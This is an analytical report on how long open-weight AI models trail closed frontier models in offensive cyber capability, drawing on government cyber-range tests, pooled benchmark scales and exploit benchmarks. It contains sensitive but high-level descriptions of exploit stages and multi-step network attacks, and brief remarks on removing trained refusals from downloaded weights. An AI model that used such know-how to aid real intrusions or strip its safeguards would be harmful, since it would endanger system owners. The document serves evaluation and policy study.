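# How long a lead in AI offensive cyber capability lasts before rivals catch up

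## What a capability lag is and how it is counted in months

AI models can now do much of the work of breaking into computer systems. The strongest come from a few American companies, chiefly Anthropic and OpenAI, which keep the models on their own servers and sell access to them. Some months later, other companies, most of them Chinese, reach roughly the same level with models that anyone can download. This delay is a capability lag, the time between the first model to reach a level of capability and a rival's first model to reach it. Its length matters to defenders because they can use the time to repair software before attackers everywhere have a comparable model. It might also matter to governments, since a state with early access to the best model could use it against states that have nothing comparable.

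The frontier is the highest capability that any known model has reached by a given date. A capability lag is the distance behind that frontier, and researchers usually measure it in months.

### From a flaw to a working attack

An attack on software begins with a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone make a program do what it should not. A standard example is the buffer overflow, in which a program accepts more data than it has set aside room for and the surplus spills into neighbouring memory. Finding such a flaw can mean reading through a great deal of code until one line looks wrong. An exploit is a further piece of work. It is code that takes advantage of the flaw, and for a buffer overflow that means working out exactly which input corrupts the memory in such a way that the program crashes or runs the attacker's commands. The research group Epoch AI draws this line in *Are Mythos’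 cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and points out that an attacker needs both skills. A defender can get a long way with the first, because someone who has found a flaw can often fix it without ever building an exploit. (An exploit still helps, as proof that the flaw is real.)

An attacker seldom reaches the data or controls he wants with one exploit on one machine. He has to look around, collect passwords, move to the next machine and repeat the process until he gets there. Testers imitate this stage with cyber ranges. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, describes its ranges as simulated networks with a chain of weaknesses, starting just after the attacker has got in. A model has to work through the chain without human help. AISI also tests narrower skills with capture-the-flag tasks,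 in which the model must break into a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag.

The distinction between these skills matters for counting the lag, because a model can be close to the frontier in one and far behind in another. In June 2026, the best models already scored near the maximum on every test Epoch AI knew of for finding vulnerabilities in source code, and a test that every model passes can't show which models are ahead. Most published figures for the cyber lag therefore measure the lag in building exploits and carrying out attacks through networks. The lag in finding vulnerabilities might be shorter or longer.

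### Closed and open weights

Developers train an AI model by adjusting its parameters, or weights, until it behaves as they want. The Chinese model Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026). Anyone with the file of weights and enough computing power can run the model.

A closed-weight model is one whose parameters stay private, so customers can use it only through the developer's service. Because every request passes through the developer's machines, the developer can screen requests, watch for signs of an attack, ban accounts, tighten its filters when somebody finds a way round them, and take the model offline. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. AISI notes that publication permanently removes all of those controls, and Constantin (2026) remarks in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking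 skills* that nobody can recall an open model after people have downloaded it. People copy the files and pass them on, and no developer or government can see how a copy is used on a private computer. The only remaining safeguard is whatever caution was trained into the weights, such as refusing harmful requests, and the holder of the weights can often train that away.

Many people want open weights because of this same freedom. A hospital or a bank can run such a model without sending its data to anyone, and researchers can study its insides. Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, also argues that open-weight models help more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention, according to the ChinaTechNews.com report *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026).

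Researchers who measure the lag mostly compare open-weight models with closed ones. This is close to a comparison of China with the United States, though the two do not coincide. The model data that Epoch AI publishes include Chinese models that Alibaba offers only through its service, and open-weight models from OpenAI and Google. In cyber work, however, the leading open-weight models of 2026 have been Chinese, and these are the models that recur in the evidence:

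| Model | Developer | Access | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic (US) | Closed weights | 24 November 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic (US) | Closed weights | 5 February 2026 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI (US) | Closed weights | 5 February 2026 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic (US) | Closed weights, selected partners only | 7 April 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI (US) | Closed weights | 23 April 2026 |
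| DeepSeek V4-Pro | DeepSeek (China) | Open weights | 24 April 2026 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic (US) | Closed weights | 9 June 2026 |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai (China) | Open weights | June 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI (US) | Closed weights | by 20 July 2026 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI (China) | Open weights | service 16 July 2026, weights due by 27 July |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai (China) | Open weights | August 2026 |
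| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI (China) | Open weights | service 23 October 2026, weights by 5 November |

A few of these dates come from passing mentions. The newsletter Import AI (2026) compared Kimi K3 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 20 July, so the OpenAI model was out by then. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, date GLM-5.3 to August but don't give a day. The dates for Kimi K3 come from a joint assessment by UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

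### The subtraction

To count a lag, one needs a test that models from both sides have taken, and a list of dates. Take the rival's model and note its score, S, and its date, D. Then go back through the frontier models to the earliest one that scored S or higher, and call its date T. The lag L is

L = D − T

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applies this rule, but counts an open-weight model only if it beat every open-weight model before it. Without that condition, a small model released today with the abilities of a 2024 model would produce a lag of two years, even though another open-weight model had matched that level long ago.

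*How far behind are open models?* measures the lag the same way, from the date a closed model first passes a given score to the date an open model does. Its example comes from general AI tests. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. For any score that o1-preview was the first closed model to pass and R1 the first open model to pass, the lag was 4.3 months. Each score has its own lag, so a single test can yield several, and averaging them hides some of the variation.

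The method assumes that every important model was tested, which is rarely true. Skipping a frontier model that would have passed the mark earlier makes T too late and the lag too short, while skipping a rival's model that would have done so makes D too late and the lag too long. Scores also carry statistical error, so "scored S or higher" needs a rule for near ties. A lenient rule, which counts a rival as caught up when its score is not clearly worse, gives a shorter lag than a strict one. Epoch AI reports the lag under both rules for its general index.

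### Why the figure looks backward

The lag is the number of months between the leader reaching a level of capability and a rival matching it. If an open-weight model comes out today with a lag of five months, it is about as good as the best closed models were five months ago. The lag does not determine when an open-weight model will match today's best closed model.

People usually want that second date, but attaching each lag to the month in which the frontier model appeared makes the most recent lags look short, even if nothing about the race has changed. Suppose it is December, and rivals have matched some of the marks that closed models first crossed in September but not others. The completed lags can be no longer than three months, and the slower cases are missing from the data. *How far behind are open models?* avoids this problem by attaching each lag to the date of the open model that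 closed it, which addresses only the backward question.

One can use the backward-looking figure as a forecast by assuming that rivals will match the next advance as fast as they matched the last. This is a reasonable first guess when progress is steady, but a poor one after a sudden jump. AISI made this point in the summer of 2026 about its own estimate, which covered models that had caught up with the frontier of the previous winter. It did not treat the estimate as predicting whether open-weight models would repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

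A lag in months also differs from a lead in points. On a chart of scores over time, the lag is the horizontal distance between two curves and the lead is the vertical distance. If the frontier rises by r points a month, a rival L months behind trails by about r × L points, so the lead can grow while the lag stays the same if progress speeds up. At the pace of 2026, two models four months apart may differ a great deal in what they can break into.

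The lag also depends on the day it is measured, because it grows between the rival's releases. If it is four and a half months on the day the rival releases a model, it will be six and a half months two months later unless the rival has released a better one. Some estimates measure the lag only on release days, when it is at a low point. Epoch AI averages it over every day in the period it studies, which includes the growth between releases.

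### When the clock starts and stops

A model becomes available in stages, each with its own date. The developer has it first, as a partly trained checkpoint and then in finished form. The developer may then give a chosen group access first or sell it to the public straight away. An open-weight model has one more date, when the developer posts the weights for download, which can be some weeks after the model becomes available as a service.

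Claude Mythos Preview and its successor show how much the choice of starting date matters when counting a lag. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work at Anthropic, write in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Mythos Preview was the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. Anthropic therefore gave it only to trusted defenders, starting on 7 April 2026, under a programme called Project Glasswing that was meant to give them a head start. Anthropic also had an earlier, weaker checkpoint, and Epoch AI traces some of the public disagreement about the model to testers who had measured that checkpoint instead of the April version. The successor, Mythos 5, followed on 9 June.

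Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* said the model was available immediately through the company's own service and that the weights would follow by 4 November. Constantin dates the launch to Friday 23 October. For the roughly twelve days between those dates, as Maier observed at the time, the model was "open-weight" only in intention. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed on 5 November that the files were on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models.

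In December AISI reported in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the two models did about equally well on three new cyber ranges, and that no open-weight model had reached this level before. Because the two models match, the lag can be calculated. Counted from the release of Mythos 5, it is 136 days (about four and a half months) to the launch of Kimi K3.1 Pro, or 149 days (just under five months) to the publication of its weights. Counted from 7 April, when the first partners received Mythos Preview, it is 199 days (six and a half months) to the launch, or 212 days (seven months) to the publication of the weights.

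The seven-month figure counts from April, but under a strict reading of the formula, the count for a rival that matched Mythos 5 starts in June, because Anthropic found that model modestly better than Mythos Preview at tasks like building exploits. Counting from April measures how long it took for a model at least as good as Mythos Preview to become available for download. Seven months is an upper limit on that time, if the ranges are a fair test, because another open-weight model could have passed Mythos Preview's somewhat lower level earlier.

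Which pair of dates is best depends on who is asking. Somebody who worries about criminals should stop the clock at the weights, since only then can they run the model unwatched. A researcher comparing the technical skill of two companies would rather have the dates on which each first had the capability in-house. Write h for the time that the frontier company kept its model to itself before the date in the records, and k for the same delay at the rival. Then the lag between the two in-house dates is

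L + h − k

The published lag matches the in-house lag if both companies wait equally long. It is too short if Anthropic waits longer than Moonshot, and too long if Moonshot waits longer. Outsiders usually have to guess at both delays. For a state that hoped to use its lead, the in-house lag would be only a starting point. The exclusive window, the part of the lag in which the state could use the capability and its rival could not, also depends on who has access and how soon they can act.

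### What a rival may hold back

An open-weight model is a lower bound on what a rival state may have in secret, because the state can download it like anyone else. The state may also have something stronger, and Kimi K3.1 Pro provides an unusually well-documented case. Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of the model it released, because it did not want its open weights to advance what freely available models can do in this area. It had also trained a version without those cuts, and Constantin reports that this version did better on the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws. The date when the stronger version first reached the level of Mythos 5 is not public, and the release gives no information about whether the Chinese government has ever used it.

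A state can go further without the company's cooperation. Moonshot AI describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the stage after the base model is built, which includes practice on tasks with checkable results. Kimi K3's weights were due to be public by late July. An intelligence service with enough computing power and skilled staff could have secretly begun its own post-training on them, aimed at hacking alone. It could also have used distillation, which means training on the outputs of a stronger model.

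Unreleased American models can also distort the published lag. Epoch AI warns that leading closed-weight companies do not always release their most capable models, for safety, business or competitive reasons, so its estimates may understate the gap. Unreleased Chinese models make the true lag shorter than the published one, and there is no good reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

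## Estimates that pool many benchmarks into one scale

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. No single benchmark works well for tracking progress over several years, because new models soon score near the maximum on an easy one and old models score near zero on a hard one. Testers also change which benchmarks they run, so two models released eighteen months apart may have none in common. Researchers therefore pool results from many benchmarks to estimate one ability score for each model. They can then find when closed-weight models first reached the score of today's best open-weight model.

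### One ability score per model

The usual tool is item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams. It estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together, from the record of who got what right. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) uses the simplest version. Model i has an ability θᵢ, task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the model solves the task with probability

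p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A model solves a task half the time when its ability equals the task's difficulty. CAISI estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit its table of models' test results.

The formula is easier to use in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The odds here are e^(θᵢ − δⱼ). When two models attempt the same task, its difficulty cancels, and the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference between their abilities. CAISI stretches the scale so that a difference of 400 points means tenfold odds, the same convention as in chess ratings:

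gap in points = 400 × log₁₀(ratio of odds)

Suppose a model solves some task half the time, so its odds are 1 to 1. A model 400 points stronger has odds of 10 to 1 and solves it 91% of the time. If the weaker model solves a harder task only 10% of the time, the stronger one solves it 53% of the time. On a task that the weaker model solves 99% of the time, the stronger one reaches 99.9%, and a tester would need thousands of attempts to notice the difference.

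The fit can also estimate scores missing from the table. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4-Pro on only part of CTF-Archive, a set of 285 difficult capture-the-flag challenges, and used the model's estimated ability to predict a score of 32% on the full set. The method has to assume only one kind of ability, and this version also assumes that every task separates strong models from weak ones equally sharply. CAISI chose it because it is simple and predicts results well.

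CAISI fits a separate scale for cyber. For its GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI based this scale on CTF-Archive, the exploit-building test ExploitBench, and two older benchmarks, Cybench and CVE-Bench. It found that GLM-5.2, released on 16 June 2026, was about as capable in cyber as Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February, a lag of 131 days, or 4.3 months. The comparison is fairly clean because CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, so a hosting company could not have degraded the model. CAISI also tested the newest closed-weight models with their outer safeguards switched off, so blocked requests did not lower their scores.

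### Turning points into months

Epoch AI publishes a general index of model ability, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and a version for cyber alone, the Cyber ECI. In June 2026 the cyber version combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model builds exploits. In October, Lee and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used it to compare the two groups of models. The top open-weight model was GLM-5.3. (CAISI had also called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model in September, as Fasano and colleagues note.) Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the scores needed to follow the calculation:

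| Model | Cyber ECI | Release |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 157 | 5 March 2026 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 165 | 7 April 2026 (partners only) |
| GPT-5.5 | 162 | 23 April 2026 |
| GLM-5.3 | 160 | August 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | 171 | by October 2026 |

The simplest way to express the lag in months is to look up when a model first passed the score. GPT-5.4 fell short of 160 in March, and Mythos Preview passed it on 7 April. The estimate was published on 16 October, 6.3 months after that date and 7.4 months after the release of GPT-5.4, so the published figure of six to seven months seems to be measured back from October. But GLM-5.3 came out in August, when the lag was between 3.8 and 4.8 months, depending on the day of release. That is close to what CAISI found for GLM-5.2.

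The alternative is to divide the gap in points by the rate at which the frontier is rising. In late October GLM-5.3 was 11 points behind. The frontier had risen 14 points in the seven and a half months since GPT-5.4, or about 1.9 a month, which makes the lag about six months. But most of that rise came in a single jump in April. The frontier had gained only 6 points in the six and a half months since Mythos Preview, and at that rate the lag is about a year. Looking up the date is safer when progress comes in jumps, but the answer then depends on when one or two models were released.

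The Cyber ECI is also rougher than CAISI's scale. Epoch AI collected the scores from public leaderboards, developers' reports and, in some cases, published charts. Some benchmarks allow one attempt per task, while others allow eight or more. Mantell and Stewart warn that some models' scores rest on only a few tests. The index also shares data with the other estimates, which is part of the reason when they agree. It includes capture-the-flag and cyber range results from AISI, two sets of results from the safety research firm Lyptus Research, and three of the four benchmarks behind CAISI's cyber scale.

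### Time horizons

Ability scores have no natural unit, and few people have any feeling for what 160 points means. A time horizon expresses ability in hours instead. The evaluation group METR developed the method for software tasks, and Peters (2025), in *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, applied it to hacking. Human experts do each task, or estimate how long it would take them, and that time stands in for the task's difficulty. The researcher then fits a curve of the same shape as CAISI's, with the logarithm of the human time t in place of δ:

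p = 1 / (1 + e^−b(log₂ H − log₂ t))

H is the time horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time, and b describes how steeply its success falls as tasks get longer. If the frontier's horizon doubles every D months, a rival's lag is

L = D × log₂(H of the leader / H of the rival)

Lyptus Research carried out the largest cyber study of this type in 2026. According to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 452*, the study used seven existing benchmarks and a new set of 291 tasks, and ten offensive security professionals calibrated the time estimates. The models ranged from GPT-2, released in 2019, to GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6. The best had a horizon of 3.2 hours. GLM-5, an open-weight model Z.ai released in February 2026, was 5.7 months behind the closed frontier.

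The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports the study's finding that the frontier's horizon doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. GLM-5's lag also happens to be 5.7 months, so on the recent trend it was one doubling behind and could handle tasks about half as long as the best closed models could.

Estimates of the doubling time vary and have tended to fall. METR's original figure for software was about seven months, and Peters found about five for cyber in mid-2025. AISI, using its own tasks, has revised its cyber estimate from eight months to 4.7. The horizon grows 2.8 times in a year if it doubles every eight months, and 5.9 times if it doubles every 4.7. The revision also shortens any lag calculated from the doubling time. A rival whose horizon is half the leader's is eight months behind on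 AISI's old estimate and 4.7 months behind on the new one, with no change in either model. If progress speeds up and the ratio between two models' horizons stays the same, the lag in months also gets shorter.

A time horizon means little outside the study that produced it. Peters estimated a horizon of six minutes for the best models of mid-2025. Lyptus estimated 3.2 hours for models released about eight months later, which is 32 times as long, or five doublings. That would imply one doubling every seven weeks, far faster than either study found. Most of the difference probably comes from the design of the tests. In *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025), Peters himself lists as a limit of the earlier work that it gave models only one try at each task. A lag is therefore safer to use than a horizon, provided that both models were tested in the same study, as they were for Lyptus's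 5.7-month estimate.

### How far behind open-weight models are in general

Most work on pooled scores measures general AI capability, using tests of mathematics, science, programming and reasoning. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found an average lag of four months on Epoch AI's general index between January and May 2026. The average gap was 8 points, so the frontier was moving at about 2 points a month. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, published in October 2025, was a lag of three months and a gap of 7 points.

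CAISI's estimates of the general lag are longer. In May 2026 it put DeepSeek V4-Pro about eight months behind the frontier. In July it estimated a lag of 6.1 months for GLM-5.2, which it found level with GPT-5.2, released by OpenAI on 11 December 2025. yaroslavvb had found GLM-5.2 level with a newer model, GPT-5.4, which was only 3.4 months old, using an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models.

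*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the shortest recent figure, using another Artificial Analysis index, one designed for comparisons over time. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on it, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before the Kimi weights came out. By 3 December, when Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368, the lag had grown to 93 days. Raschka also found that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

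| Estimate | Field | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | 4.3 months at release |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months in October, about 4–5 at release |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5 | 5.7 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | General | DeepSeek V4-Pro | about 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | 6.1 months at release |
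| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months at release |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | General | Best model on each day | 4 months on average |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.1 months at release, 3.1 in December |

### Why the figures differ

Part of the spread is real, since the estimates cover different models released over ten months. But the two general figures for GLM-5.2 alone differ by almost a factor of two, so the choice of tests must also matter a good deal.

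One likely cause is that developers can train for tests they can see. *How far behind are open models?* compares nine public benchmarks with eight private ones, whose questions are not openly available, and finds that open models lag by four to six months on the public tests and eight to ten on the private ones. It suggests that this is because developers of open-weight models tune them to do well on known tests or do not fully remove test questions from their training data. CAISI saw something similar with GLM-5.2. Z.ai had placed the model between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, but it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a private CAISI test in which a model rewrites a program in another language. It trailed GPT-5.5 by 36 percentage points on PortBench but by only 6 on SWE-Bench Verified, a public test. The contrast was much weaker against Opus 4.8, which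 it trailed by 19 points on PortBench and 12 on SWE-Bench Verified.

But the difference between public and private tests may be smaller than it looks. People who run private tests often rent a Chinese developer's open-weight model from another provider, to avoid revealing the questions to the developer. A faulty set-up at that provider lowers the model's score. OpenAI has also had access to most of the problems in FrontierMath, a private mathematics benchmark, which could have raised its scores and made the lag look longer. I still expect a lag based on public tests to be somewhat too short. This applies to cyber, since ExploitBench and CTF-Archive are both public.

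Tests that are too easy also hide differences between models. In CAISI's assessment, GLM-5.2 scored 97.8% on a set of high-school competition problems and Mythos Preview scored 95.0%, but scores this close to the maximum barely measure the gap between the two models. Faulty questions make this worse, because even a perfect model would fail them and look weaker than it is. Epoch AI tries to correct for this in its cyber index. ExploitGym, which presents a large test of exploit-building, estimates that an attacker could fully exploit only 60–70% of the test's vulnerabilities, so Epoch AI treats 65% as a perfect score.

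The choice of reference model can move the lag by months even when nobody disputes the scores. In the data that Epoch AI published with its general estimate, Z.ai's GLM-5.1 scores 149.94, which is practically level with GPT-5 at 150.00 and GPT-5.1 at 149.71. But GPT-5 was eight months old when GLM-5.1 came out, and GPT-5.1 was less than five months old. Because the frontier had barely moved between the two GPT releases, a tiny difference in score becomes a large difference in time. Researchers also differ over which closed-weight models count. Raschka uses only those that the public could buy, while the Cyber ECI includes Mythos Preview.

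The error bars are wide as well. The confidence interval for GLM-5.1 runs from 147.55 to 157.07, and at the top of that range the model would be ahead of GPT-5.4, which was then one month old. This range overstates the uncertainty about the lag, because nearly every model's interval stretches much further up than down. That suggests an error in the scale itself, which would shift all the models together and mostly cancel in a comparison between two of them. Still, Epoch AI's 90% interval for how many months Mythos Preview was ahead of the cyber trend ran from 3 to 13. A difference of a month or two between two pooled estimates is well within that uncertainty.

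### Is the cyber lag longer than the general one?

Epoch AI's headline figures suggest that the lag is longer in cyber, at six to seven months, than in AI generally, at four months. But the cyber figure is for one model, GLM-5.3, about two months after its release, while the general figure is an average over every day from January to May. At release, GLM-5.3's cyber lag was four to five months, which is not clearly different from the general average.

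The best comparison would use one model, one method and one date, as CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 does. It found the opposite, with a shorter lag in cyber (4.3 months) than in general capability (6.1 months). The public cyber tests may have overstated GLM-5.2's ability, but CAISI's general scale also relies mostly on public tests.

The evidence for a longer cyber lag is better for late 2025. CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking that November. The model scored 84% on a set of graduate-level science questions, close to GPT-5's 87%, but only 40% on Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag tasks, where GPT-5 scored 74%. GPT-5's odds of success were about 1.3 times Kimi K2 Thinking's on the science questions and about 4 times on Cybench. Kimi K2 Thinking also did worse on both cyber tests than Claude Opus 4, which was then five and a half months old.

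Kimi K3.1 Pro may be another such case. Its weights came out 64 days after a closed-weight model had reached the same general score, but about five months after Mythos 5, the model it matched on AISI's cyber ranges. Moonshot had deliberately held back the model's training in cyberattacks, so the difference partly reflects the company's decision and is weak evidence that cyber skill is harder to copy.

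The estimates don't show that lags are always longer in cyber than in other fields. Z.ai's mid-2026 models were about as far behind in cyber as in other fields, or perhaps less far behind. A developer can fall behind in cyber by neglecting it or by choosing to hold back, and can presumably catch up by giving it more attention.

### What one number leaves out

Two models with the same pooled score can be good at different things. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the general index but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering alone. The same happens within cyber. In CAISI's tests, GPT-5.5 beat Mythos Preview on capture-the-flag challenges, while Mythos Preview was well ahead at building exploits. A rival that matched either model's pooled score would not necessarily match that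 model on any particular skill.

A pooled score can hide a model's weak spots, which matters more for attacks than for most work because an attack usually fails if any one stage fails. Suppose two models both average 70% across the three stages of an attack, and the stages are independent. The first model succeeds 70% of the time at each stage and completes the whole attack 34% of the time. The second succeeds 95% of the time at two stages and 20% at the third, and completes the attack only 18% of the time. A pooled score could rank the two as equals. It also would not show that the second model has a single weakness, which a determined developer might fix quickly or a human hacker could cover by doing that stage.

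AISI estimates lags separately by skill, and it found that GLM-5.2 was four months behind on narrow cyber tasks and seven months behind on cyber ranges. The lag in finding vulnerabilities is harder to estimate because the Cyber ECI mostly measures exploit-building. An open-weight model could match the frontier at finding vulnerabilities and still appear half a year behind on the index.

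## Government tests that put rival models through the same attacks

AISI could measure the lag separately for each skill because it ran the models itself. Testers who do this can give every model the same tasks, tools and budget, whereas some pooled scores mix results from different sources. They can also see where in an attack a weaker model gets stuck. The samples are small, though, because one run through a simulated network can use tens of millions of tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. Testers therefore try only a few models, about ten times each. AISI published such comparisons in July and December 2026, and it joined CAISI in July to test Kimi K3.

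### GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro

For its July comparison, AISI used 70 narrow tasks, each testing one skill, such as attacking a website, breaking weak encryption or working out what a program does without its source code. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 suit an apprentice, 19 suit a practitioner with three to ten years' experience, and eight suit an expert with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

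At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI also ran its full set of 96 tasks with a larger budget of 50 million tokens per task, and each open-weight model still matched the same closed models.

AISI then put the models through The Last Ones, a cyber range that imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The model starts inside the network and has to steal sensitive data from a protected database. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the steps as grouped into nine milestones. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

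GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that was not at the cyber frontier even at release. V4-Pro must therefore be more than seven months behind the frontier on this range, longer than AISI's headline estimate of four to seven months.

This also weakens the evidence that the lag is shrinking. AISI had found a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, in internal tests that it has not published in detail. The lag is clearly shorter on the narrow tasks, at four to five months. But on The Last Ones, the lags of nearly seven months and more than seven months are consistent with the 2025 range.

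On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model. It kept pace with Opus 4.6, which is four months older, until it stalled at step 11, about a third of the way through the attack. Its lag up to that point matched its lag on the narrow tasks, so much of the longer lag on the range comes from that one step. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the skill to get past it or could not sustain its planning over such a long task. AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because it has fewer of them.

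The open-weight models were also much cheaper. AISI calculated these costs from the developers' advertised prices:

| Model | Full run of 100 million tokens | Average task that both models in the pair always solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $85 | $15.17 |
| GLM-5.2 | $46 | $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $85 | $12.50 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | $0.28 |

One full run with Opus 4.5 costs as much as 71 with V4-Pro. If V4-Pro succeeds at a task occasionally, an attacker can make up for part of its weakness by running it many times, but repetition helps little if it always gets stuck at the same step. On tasks that both models solve every time, the open-weight model has caught up and is cheaper to use.

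### Kimi K3 on the same range

UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 a week after its launch, before its weights were due to be released. They could run only a small selection of tests because of how the model was hosted. On The Last Ones, with each model limited to 100 million tokens, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most cyber-capable US models. It completed the attack in one of its ten runs. Four publicly released closed-weight models had already completed it, and the best two did so in six and seven runs out of ten.

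Earlier results on the range help convert these steps into months. In April, AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and Opus 4.6 averaged 16, according to Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs*.

| Model | Date | Average step reached, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 11 |
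| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 17 |
| Most cyber-capable US models | As of July 2026 | 28.5 |

The first closed model in the table to do at least as well as Kimi K3 was Mythos Preview, which came out 100 days earlier, making the lag 3.3 months. But Opus 4.6 was only one step short of Kimi K3, a difference that could easily be chance over ten runs, and counting from its release makes the lag 5.3 months. Both figures are shorter than GLM-5.2's lag of nearly seven months on the same range, although Kimi K3 came out only a month after GLM-5.2. Moonshot's model was probably better than Z.ai's at this kind of task, since Chinese developers as a group could hardly have caught up that much in a month. If so, a lag measured on one range depends heavily on whose model is the latest.

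### ExploitBench

The joint assessment also tested whether Kimi K3 could build exploits. It used *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), a benchmark built from 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. V8 is a hard target because it runs on billions of devices and Google protects it with several layers of defenses, all of which stay on during the test. Google offers $10,000 to the first person who submits a working exploit for any of these flaws.

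The model receives the vulnerable version of V8, a short description of the bug and the official fix, so it does not have to find the flaw itself. It then has 300 turns to build the most powerful exploit it can, with each turn consisting of some thinking and one use of a tool. Lee and Brumley limit turns because a spending limit would penalise expensive models and a time limit would penalise those with slow servers.

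Most earlier tests counted an exploit as a success once the program crashed. ExploitBench instead awards up to 16 flags, arranged in five tiers:

1. The model's input reaches the faulty code.
2. The input triggers the flaw, for example by crashing the program.
3. The exploit gains some control over memory inside the sandbox, the enclosure in which V8 confines untrusted code.
4. The exploit gains control over memory outside the sandbox.
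5. The exploit takes over the program and can run any code the attacker chooses, which is called arbitrary code execution.

A program grades the attempts, partly by hiding random values that only a working exploit could retrieve, so a model gets no credit for claiming success.

The gap between the second tier and the fifth was large. In May 2026, Lee and Brumley reported that eight publicly available models routinely reached the faulty code and triggered crashes. Of these, only GPT-5.5 achieved arbitrary code execution, on a single flaw and only when it ran in OpenAI's own harness, the software that gives a model its tools and working loop. Mythos Preview, running in the standard harness, achieved it on 18 of the 41 flaws.

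CAISI ran its own version of ExploitBench in its July assessment of GLM-5.2, and reported the percentage of available flags each model won. Its capture-the-flag results are useful for comparison:

| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 39.3% |

GLM-5.2 scored slightly higher, 24%, in the joint assessment later that month, so scores from the two reports are not exactly comparable. Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while the top US models, which the assessment did not name, averaged 76.2%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

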